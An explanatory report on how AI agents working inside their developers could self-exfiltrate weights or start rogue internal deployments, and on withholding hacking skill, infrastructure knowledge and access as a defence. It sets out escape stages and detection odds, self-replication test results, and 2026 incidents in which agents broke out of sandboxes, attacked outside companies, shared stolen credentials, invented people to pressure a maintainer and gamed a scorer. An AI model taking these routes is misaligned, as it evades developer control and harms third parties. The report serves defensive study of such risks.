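# Limiting the capabilities that would let an AI agent escape from inside its developer

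## Self-exfiltration, rogue deployment and the idea of withholding capabilities

Companies that build large AI models often use them internally as agents, which act over many steps through tools such as a command line or a code repository. These agents write software, run experiments and help train later models, and they work close to the computers that hold the model itself. If the model were misaligned, pursuing aims its developer did not intend, it might use that position to copy itself to outside machines or to run secretly on the developer's own. One proposed defence is capability limitation, in which the developer withholds what the agent would need to escape, chiefly hacking skill, knowledge of the company's infrastructure, and detailed access to the systems that train and run models.

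### Weights and the agents that work near them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and uses them to calculate an output from an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model as often as the hardware allows. The hardware may be ordinary. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B runs on two data-centre chips that cloud companies rent for $5 to $8 an hour, though the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and far more of it.

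Ordinary customers have no access to a model's weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment, by contrast, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal deployment often starts well before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Sometimes no release follows. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had no plan to release a system it called "Model 2", although SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's own staff used it heavily.

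Suppose an engineer asks such an agent to find out whether a change to the training method helps. The agent reads the company's code, writes the change, starts a test run on a cluster of machines, reads the logs when the run crashes, fixes the fault, compares the results and adds the new code to the shared codebase. Stix and colleagues expect future agents to carry out this whole cycle with little human help, and say they would need computing power, analysis tools and internet access. Unless the company sets limits, the agents might also have permission to read, change and run their own weights, or the systems meant to oversee them.

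That was partly speculation, since in 2025 there was no public evidence of what internal agents could access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has since provided some. It describes how the company used Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, in some settings without frequent human interaction. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the company was assessing. Anthropic concluded that limited access alone could not rule out any of them.

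### Escape and rogue internal deployment

Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. In a rogue internal deployment, the weights stay on the developer's machines, but copies of the model run there without the developer's knowledge or safety measures. Anthropic assesses the two as separate pathways to harm. The idea of a rogue deployment comes from Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned. In *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Shlegeris applies the term to any copy of a model running without the developer's safety measures, whether a person or the model started it.

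A rogue internal deployment can be simple. An agent might be doing development work on a machine that holds its own weights, at a company where a weaker, trusted model reads everything the agent does. The agent could write a short program that loads those weights and starts a second copy whose output no monitor reads. Shlegeris thinks twenty lines of Python might be enough. The copy would need little computing power at first. Ten chips for an hour could allow it thousands of unmonitored actions, all spent looking for a more lasting foothold.

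The two events call for different defences. Exfiltration requires moving a very large file out of a data centre, so a cap on outgoing data (an egress limit) may stop it or at least expose it. The cap doesn't stop a copy that stays inside, but the developer knows where its own data centre is and can shut it down, though this would be disruptive. It can't shut down servers that belong to someone else.

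Whether self-exfiltration or rogue internal deployment is worse is a matter of judgement. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* ranks rogue internal deployment first, because copies inside the company could use far more computing power and interfere with its work. If they used, say, a quarter of the company's computing power unnoticed and could tamper with whatever else was running, they would in effect control its core operations, including its safety research. An exfiltrated copy would have far fewer resources but could still do harm, for instance by making it dangerous for developers to slow down while a rogue system was at large. The essay concedes that it is quite unclear how feasible severe internal deployments are, and describes them as most plausible once AI systems run most AI research and people have lost track of the details.

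Self-exfiltration and rogue deployment both differ from theft by humans, although the results can look alike. A foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee might steal the weights, and outside hackers who fail to get the weights out might secretly run the model inside the company instead. In self-exfiltration, the model steals its own weights, and the company has already given it an account on its systems. The defences overlap heavily, and Shlegeris suggests that protection against human insiders and outside attackers might mostly be enough against a scheming model too. However, limiting a model's capabilities, such as its ability to hack, does not make it harder for humans to steal.

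An agent can also leave its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems, without escaping in either sense. It reaches machines it should not, but its weights have not moved and its developer can still switch it off. Several incidents in 2026 involved this kind of unwanted action on outside systems. For example, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test, in an incident Anthropic later analysed. Models under test at the UK's AI Security Institute also targeted real people and organisations, as Transformer recounted in *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Leaving a sandbox may be a step towards gaining access to the weights.

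*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a related term, self-replication, for an agent that deploys a complete working replica of itself, with weights, code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. An agent built on a freely downloadable model can do that without stealing anything, because the model's weights are already public.

### Leike's argument

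The case for treating escape as the central danger goes back to *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023) by Jan Leike, who was then at OpenAI. Developers had by then begun to test models for many worrying abilities, including helping with biological weapons, persuading people, finding security flaws and making long-term plans. Many of these matter because a person might misuse them. Leike argued that the key question for misalignment is whether the model could steal its own weights.

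A developer controls a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. A controlled model may still do damage, but the developer can stop the model after noticing, which limits the damage. That limit disappears once a copy runs on someone else's server. The server's owner may be slow or unwilling to help, and copies are so easy to make and so hard to find that Leike considered exfiltration probably impossible to reverse. If a model is able to escape, its developer has to show that it would not choose to, which is much harder than showing that it could not.

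Leike saw at least three ways a model could get its weights out. It might persuade an employee to take them, trick an employee into doing so, or exploit flaws in the infrastructure it runs on. Whether any of these works depends on the company as much as on the model. If many employees can reach the weights directly, there are more people to persuade or deceive. The ability to self-exfiltrate therefore has no fixed threshold, and a developer has to measure it against its own defences. For Leike, this meant testing whether the model can persuade the company's real engineers and find bugs in the software that guards its real servers. A generic hacking test gives only a rough indication. Better security also means that any model that does get through will be more capable, and so able to do more harm afterwards.

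Two parts of Leike's argument need adjusting for internal agents. Leike proposed, as a rule of thumb for the near future, that a developer controls a model if the model runs on the developer's servers. This fails for a rogue internal deployment, because the developer can't restrict or delete a copy it doesn't know about. Leike also gave little weight to skill in machine-learning research, because an escaping model need only install and debug the software that runs it. That seems right for a model leaving the company's servers, but a model trying to stay hidden among the company's own training runs has more use for a detailed understanding of how those runs work.

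### From measuring the ability to removing it

Leike proposed tracking models' ability to self-exfiltrate and demanding evidence of alignment once a model had it. Capability limitation starts from the same premises but tries to keep the model from having that ability.

It starts from the difficulty of verifying alignment. Good behaviour is evidence of alignment, but a model with hidden aims might also behave well while it expected to be caught. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could decide not to act at all, or to act only in ways that would go unnoticed for months, and that a clean record would then prove little. The company thought this very unlikely for its earlier models, but it gave less weight to experience with them when judging Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was larger than before. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk as very low. By August it had changed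 the rating to "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in security tests.

An experiment also suggests that a model's inclination to escape can depend heavily on what it believes about its situation, which makes that inclination hard to certify in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues trained an older model, Claude 3 Opus, on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a control condition. The set-up was artificial, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model would try this in ordinary work.

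If the inclination is uncertain and the result may be permanent, it makes sense to work on the means. Anthropic divides its risk assessment along this line: the model must attempt the harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. For escape one can write

P(escape) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt).

Alignment training lowers the first factor, while capability limitation, like monitoring and ordinary security, lowers the second. If the second factor were zero, an agent set on escaping would be no more dangerous in this respect than a loyal one.

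The logic is sound, but the factor will not be zero in practice, and a developer may find it hard to know how small it is. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The irreversibility premise is also weaker for rogue internal deployments, since a developer that finds one in time can end it. So the argument supports capability limitation as one layer of defence, but it does not justify ending checks on what the agent does or wants.

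### Skill, knowledge and access

An agent that set out to copy its weights would have to find the machines that store them, get past their defenses, and move or run the files. A developer can make this harder by withholding skill, knowledge or access. It can withhold skill, especially in offensive security, which is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access. It can withhold knowledge of its own infrastructure, such as where the weights are, how the internal network is laid out, and what the monitoring covers. It can also deny the agent's account permission to read the weights or start unsupervised jobs. Skill is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. Knowledge may be stored there too, if the company trained the model on its internal code, or the agent may pick it up from documents while it works. Access is controlled outside the model,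 in the settings of the company's systems.

These three can substitute for one another, which complicates the defence. A skilled intruder can discover how a network is laid out and gain permissions it wasn't given. An agent that already has permission to load its own weights hardly needs to hack anything, and Redwood Research notes that a rogue internal deployment might involve no literal hacking. Persuading an employee, the first of Leike's routes, takes no technical skill either. Removing only one of the three may therefore achieve less than expected if the other two remain plentiful.

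Withholding a skill is also different from training a model not to use it. A model that refuses to write an exploit (a program that turns a software flaw into unauthorised control) may still be able to write one. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and Stix and colleagues warn that internal tools built on these versions would lack the public product's restraints. A misaligned agent poses a more basic problem, because refusal training shapes how a model responds to requests, and an agent that escapes on its own initiative does so without being asked.

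A filter that blocks dangerous requests or outputs also leaves the skill in the model. Anthropic released one model, with the same underlying abilities, as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in areas such as cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is for a few trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted. Filters can be useful while the model runs where the developer intends, but a rogue deployment is by definition a copy running without the developer's safety measures. That copy would still lack any skill its weights never contained, at least until someone, or the copy itself, added the skill through training.

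Withholding these capabilities is difficult because the agents are strong programmers whose job is to work on the systems that need protecting. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's ability in software engineering and cybersecurity makes it better at working around restrictions. Intruders do much of what good engineers do, such as reading unfamiliar code, tracing why a permission fails or noticing that a program mishandles its input. An agent that repairs the software for scheduling training runs has to know how that software works, and one that tests changes to a model usually has to start jobs that load the model.

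Companies have strong reasons to grant this access. Stix and colleagues observe that wider access may help an agent with difficult tasks and give its developer a competitive advantage, but that it also widens the risks and makes oversight harder. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). How much a developer can withhold from such an agent depends on how the work is organised. Shlegeris leaves open whether rogue internal deployment is a serious problem, because that depends on the interface the agents need. It probably is if they do much of their research with direct access to the weights.

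## What an escape requires and how far current models get

An agent that breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the computer running its code may still have no route to its own weights. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* separates the inference server, which holds the weights and runs the model, from the scaffold server, which keeps track of the agent's work. These two will almost surely be logically different computers, and probably different physical machines. The code the agent writes usually runs on a third machine, inside the sandbox.

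### The stages of an escape

Self-exfiltration has roughly four stages. The agent leaves its sandbox, reaches its own weights, moves them out of the data centre and runs them on other computers.

Escaping a sandbox normally takes offensive-security skill, because its builders tried to close every exit. It takes much less skill if they left one open by mistake. Agents that do ordinary engineering on company machines may not be sandboxed.

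Reaching the weights depends more on knowledge and access. The agent has to know where the company stores them, and it needs an account that can read them or the hacking skill to get one. An agent whose job includes loading models for experiments may already have the knowledge and access it needs.

To move the weights out, the agent needs an outbound connection that can carry a very large file, enough time to send it, and some knowledge of what the company's network monitoring would detect. Hacking skill helps if the agent can use it to lift the network's restrictions, but it helps little against an egress limit that the agent can't alter.

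To run the weights elsewhere, the agent must rent suitable chips or take them from somebody else. It must also be able to install, debug and maintain the software that serves the model. A developer can hardly withhold these ordinary engineering skills from an agent it uses as an engineer, so limits on capability mostly have to stop the agent before the weights leave.

An agent that sets up a rogue internal deployment skips the third stage and most of the fourth, because the company's chips are available and already have the right software. It may also skip the first if it works directly on research machines. It still needs access to the weights, permission to start a job, and a way to keep that job hidden for as long as it runs. An exfiltrated copy has less need to hide once the transfer is complete, because the developer can no longer switch it off.

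An agent could also escape partially, leaving the weights on the developer's servers. An agent program running on an outside computer could use stolen credentials to send requests to the developer's model server. The agent would not need its own chips or a large data transfer, but the developer could end its access by cancelling the credentials.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has a chance of 0.5 of leaving its sandbox, 0.2 of then reaching the weights, 0.3 of moving them out and 0.5 of getting them to run elsewhere. These numbers are invented. If the stages are independent, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is

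p = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015.

If the developer withholds skill and knowledge that the second stage needs, so that the chance of passing that stage falls from 0.2 to 0.02, p falls to 0.0015. Because the chances multiply, a tenfold cut at any one stage gives a tenfold cut overall, so the developer can target the stage that is easiest to make difficult. An internal deployment is easier because it skips the third stage. With the other numbers unchanged, the original p would then be 0.05.

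An agent that fails may try again. Let d be the chance that the company catches a failed attempt and stops the agent. Each attempt then ends in escape, with chance p, in capture, with chance (1 − p)d, or in a failure that nobody notices, which leaves the agent where it started. If S is the chance that it escapes eventually, then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

At d = 0.5, the cut at the second stage lowers S from about 3% to 0.3%, nearly the full tenfold reduction. At d = 0.01, it lowers S only from about 60% to 13%, because the agent gets more attempts, which can make up for much of its missing skill. An agent that always failed would get a hundred attempts on average before capture at d = 0.01, compared with two at d = 0.5.

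The odds of escape against capture are p / ((1 − p)d), so making success ten times less likely has almost the same effect as making capture ten times more likely. Starting from p = 0.015 and d = 0.01, raising d to 0.1 without changing the agent's skill would also reduce S to 13%. If d were zero, any agent with some chance of success would eventually escape, however many capabilities the developer had withheld.

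The stages of a real escape aren't independent. Skill at finding flaws helps an agent leave its sandbox, reach the weights and perhaps loosen the limits on outgoing traffic, and one stolen administrator's credential might get it past all three barriers. If an escape had four independent stages, each with a one-half chance of success, the agent would get through all of them one time in sixteen. If success at every stage instead depended on finding the same credential, and the agent had a one-half chance of finding it, it would get through half the time. A developer that multiplies separate estimates may therefore believe itself much safer than it is. But removing one widely useful skill might also lower the agent's chances at several stages at once.

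Attempts also aren't independent. An agent may start from a foothold or a note that an earlier agent left, in which case p, the chance of success, rises from one attempt to the next. But if the flaw that an escape requires doesn't exist, every attempt will fail. A company that notices one attempt can also close the gap before later attempts can use it.

### Tests of self-replication

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced in 2025, tests the components of self-replication separately. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running. In some tasks, the model must pass the identity checks that financial services require of customers, or buy computing time from a cloud company. AISI found that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer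 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on the same 11.

Those models were best at getting money and computing power, but they struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep their access to the machines. AISI had simplified the tasks, and it thought the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. By the multiplication above, a model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

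A low score might also mean that a model underperformed on purpose, which is called sandbagging. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of this. AISI found no model reasoning about sandbagging, although a few models detected that they were in a test and acted differently. AISI adds that its monitor might miss some kinds of sandbagging.

These results are now out of date. AISI has since reported that, in its own narrow set of hacking tasks, the length of the tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that recent models exceed that trend.

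By May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, its researchers placed an agent on one simulated machine and a vulnerable web application on another, connected by a private network. They told the agent to break into the second machine, copy a model's weights and agent software onto it, and start the model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying the wording of the instructions, the type of flaw and the software around the model.

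The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
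| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Excluding refusals makes a large difference for some models, such as Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which refused in 77 of its 124 runs. The exclusion is right here because refusal training would not hold back an agent that escaped without being asked to.

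Breaking in was often easier than making a working copy. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the agent it started to do the copying found the model files in only 26%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a smaller model, took control in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months.

The copies could also attack other machines. In one experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then took over one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

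The study gives strong evidence about the last stage of an escape from a developer and almost none about the two stages before it. The agent started on the machine that held the weights, and no egress limit restricted copying them out. The targets were easy, each with a single flaw and no further defences. In some runs the agent downloaded Qwen's public weights from the internet instead of transferring them, which would be impossible with a closed model. Opus 4.6 did this most often, so its 81% partly reflects an easier task than stealing its own weights would be. The figures also predate several model releases. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear in the incidents below, are newer than any model in the table.

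### METR's assessment of four companies

A test bed can't show what an agent could do inside a particular company. To investigate this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, a non-profit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used the models.

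METR asked whether agents at these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, which it defined as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". This definition is looser than Shlegeris's. It would seem to include agents that kept running unnoticed through the ordinary model server, even if they never accessed the weights directly.

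In early 2026, AI agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (in one, agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure) and what the companies told it about their use of agents. The agents were strongest on tasks where they could easily check their own progress, such as finding vulnerabilities, speeding up code or rebuilding an existing program. They completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

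This is a problem for a defence that concentrates on hacking skill, because the agents already had a good deal of it, and METR's reassurance rested more on their weakness in stealth and strategy. Withholding hacking skill would still remove a real strength. But stealth and strategy are harder to remove, and they could improve with general ability or with training on long, difficult tasks unrelated to security.

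The assessment has limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and the companies could redact confidential information. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months, and the models involved in that summer's incidents were newer than those it had assessed.

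### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had removed the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its products. The test also lacked the products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions. An internal research model, trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

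The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents inside them could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. They reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that service. They also turned the service into a message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a Redwood Research employee, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

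About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production workers, gained administrator-level access to one of its clusters, and downloaded four private code repositories. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. On 19 July agents also obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and credentials connected to the cloud service that stores its secrets.

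The agents did all this to raise a test score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main driver of the incident was the agents' attempt to cheat by looking up solutions. METR instead emphasises that the agents attacked Hugging Face chiefly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. It made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

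The incidents at Anthropic were smaller, and Claude did not have to break out. Anthropic (2026) describes four cases, all in hacking tests run by the same outside partner. In each, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and each was trying to retrieve a flag.

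The malicious package that Mythos 5 published reached 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. To open an email account, it first tried to buy a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for it, then used a free email provider instead. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abandon its task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide.

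AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack skill. The developers' cyber filters were switched off, and AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agents were trying to solve the range throughout, and none tried to leave the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

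None of the three organisations has reported that a model's weights left its developer's control. OpenAI shut down the research model's family and locked away its weights after the attack, but as a precaution rather than a sign of theft. The lack of a report is weaker evidence than a published finding that no weights left. Sandboxes are probably separate from inference servers, which gives some independent reason to think the weights were safe, but that reason became weaker once agents had administrator access to a research cluster.

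### What the incidents imply for capability limits

None of these agents was trying to get free, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a model would attempt to escape, but they are better evidence of whether an attempt could succeed. At OpenAI, agents used previously unknown flaws to get through the first stage against a leading developer's real defences. The ExploitGym runs also involved tens of thousands of agents, so no single agent needed a good chance of success. If each agent had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, at least one of ten thousand would almost certainly find one.

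The second stage remains largely untested. The agents were looking for test solutions and for how a scorer worked, and their own weights would have helped with neither. An agent trying to escape would have looked for the weights and had reason to avoid attention, whereas these agents at one point used OpenAI's package service so heavily that they knocked it out. Their motives are still somewhat uncertain. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. That account is second-hand and gives little context, but it is some evidence against the idea that agents break rules only to finish a task.

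An agent's motive matters less for capability limitation than for other defences, because an agent that can't find or use a flaw in its sandbox stays there whether it is trying to capture a flag or to gain its freedom. Instructions can also have a large effect, probably with little effort, but only on a model that is willing to follow them. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and software of its products.

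Removing hacking skill would have helped less with the other incidents. At Anthropic and AISI the first stage was already open, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The agent that invented people to pressure a software maintainer relied on persuasion, the first of Leike's routes out, and failed because one person was careful.

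The July attack also showed a problem with limiting one model at a time. Agents passed working methods and stolen credentials to one another, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an attack that the research model had developed. Later, a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access without having to find the original flaw. Even if a developer withholds hacking skill from its research agents, they might still use what a more skilled agent has left on the same systems.

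The events of that summer also bear on d. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using the message board to move through its network, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. That attempt would count as uncaught in the formula, because detection makes up for an agent's skill only when somebody acts on it.

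The trouble at OpenAI began before these hacking exams, in training on quite different work, so keeping such exams away from ordinary research agents would not have prevented it. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried to break through the package service to fetch them, and failed. Other agents succeeded later that month. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that such probing had become more common during the run, because agents that got around an obstacle this way were sometimes rewarded for completing the task.

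## Leaving hacking tasks out of training

A developer that wants to limit its agents' hacking skill can start by leaving hacking tasks out of their training. Anthropic has done this with some Claude models, and its published test scores give some idea of how much hacking skill those models gained anyway and how good they were at research.

### Where hacking skill comes from

A model learns about hacking from text, from general practice at coding, and from practice on security tasks.

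Training begins with a large body of text, much of it from the public web. The text includes security textbooks, descriptions of known flaws, the patches that fixed them, and exploits researchers have posted. A model that learns to predict this text also learns which mistakes programmers make and how attackers have used them. This material is mixed in with ordinary writing about programming, so a developer that wants to leave it out needs a filter that judges each document.

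Later, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In a coding task, the score may depend on whether the finished software passes its tests.

Many of the skills used to repair software also help an intruder. An engineer fixing a crash and an attacker exploiting it both start by finding an input that causes the crash and working out what went wrong in the computer's memory. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack. Its red team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, called the model's hacking skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", as quoted on a personal blog (harshitrathod, 2026).

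A developer can also apply reinforcement learning to hacking itself, and could use tasks like those in ExploitGym. Each task supplies the source code of a flawed program, an input that triggers the flaw, and a running copy to attack. Because a program can do most of the checking, a developer could run thousands of attempts as training. The developer could just as easily leave these tasks out, since somebody has to write or buy each one and removing it doesn't disturb the rest of the training.

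Hacking tasks overlap with ordinary engineering, though. Reviewing code for security flaws and fixing memory errors belong to both. A model may also practise breaking into systems during tasks not designed as security exercises, as happened at OpenAI. A developer that drops its hacking tasks therefore still has to check that its other tasks don't reward intrusion.

### Anthropic's practice from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

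Anthropic sells its Opus models for general professional work, while Mythos is its most ambitious and most restricted line. In spring 2026 it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for security reasons, and released the weaker Opus 4.7 to everyone. In its announcement, quoted by Techyes, Anthropic said that while training Opus 4.7 it had experimented with "efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while leaving other abilities alone. The phrase could cover several methods, from leaving hacking tasks out of training to unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a skill.

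Opus 4.7 was still good at hacking. The Decoder reported that it succeeded 48.6% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Some of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview may be unrelated to the experiment, because Opus 4.7 was also weaker in general.

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two Opus models, Opus 4.8 (released 28 May 2026) and Opus 5 (released 24 July 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the company deliberately withheld cyber-focused training from both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which sets out the model's test results, confirms that the company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks and attributes whatever cyber skill it has to general improvement.

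The word "deliberately" leaves open the possibility that the model still learned some hacking in training. Ordinary coding tasks may have included security problems. The training data also included material generated by other models, which might have passed on some of their hacking skill.

Anthropic's published aim was to limit misuse by customers. It had promised to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models before releasing models like Mythos more widely, and Opus 4.7 was the first model it used for this, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. In the Opus 5 card, the company says it wants to favour defenders over attackers. The card's section on misalignment risk covers how well Opus 5 can act covertly, but its argument does not use the model's weaker exploit-writing.

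Leaving hacking tasks out of training also had a commercial benefit. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi points out that a less dangerous model can have lighter filters, and reports 85% fewer interruptions than with Fable 5.

To reduce the risk of escape, a developer would have to leave hacking tasks out of the training of the models it uses itself, whereas customer misuse depends on the models that customers can reach. Anthropic used both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 extensively for its own research and engineering before releasing them. The Mythos 5.1 *System Card* (2026) records that the model had the strongest overall hacking ability of any Anthropic had released by 1 September. Leaving hacking tasks out of Opus's training does nothing to stop a Mythos agent at the same company from escaping.

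### How well the models hack

The Opus 5 card compares the model with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off the safeguards that block hacking requests, so the scores reflect underlying skill.

| Test | What it counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
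| ExploitBench | Average steps completed, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench | Full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Firefox 147 | Runs with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147 | Runs with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | Challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz is named after a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to open-source software to make it crash. Anthropic's test uses about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. The model gets a fully patched program and an entry point, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash through misuse of memory and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. The first row counts any score above zero, and the second only scores of 1.0.

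ExploitBench gives the model a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the patch that fixes the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It must then build an exploit that works against V8's normal protections. The benchmark covers 41 flaws and divides the work into 16 measurable steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. Anthropic tested the model on each flaw five times with a single uninterrupted attempt, and five times with a prompt to keep going whenever it gave up early. The averages in the table come from the runs with prompting, while the full exploits come from both sets of runs.

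The Firefox test starts from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the browser, all fixed in version 148. The model has to work out which crashes are useful, then use one to read a secret and copy it elsewhere. This is easier than attacking a real browser because the test leaves out the sandbox that Firefox puts around web pages. Anthropic ran 250 trials.

CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests longer operations. The model must carry out a series of attacks that depend on one another in a simulated network, choose between possible paths, and recover from its mistakes. The networks have monitoring that responds to intruders, and simulated employees with varying awareness of security. Anthropic used nine of the challenges.

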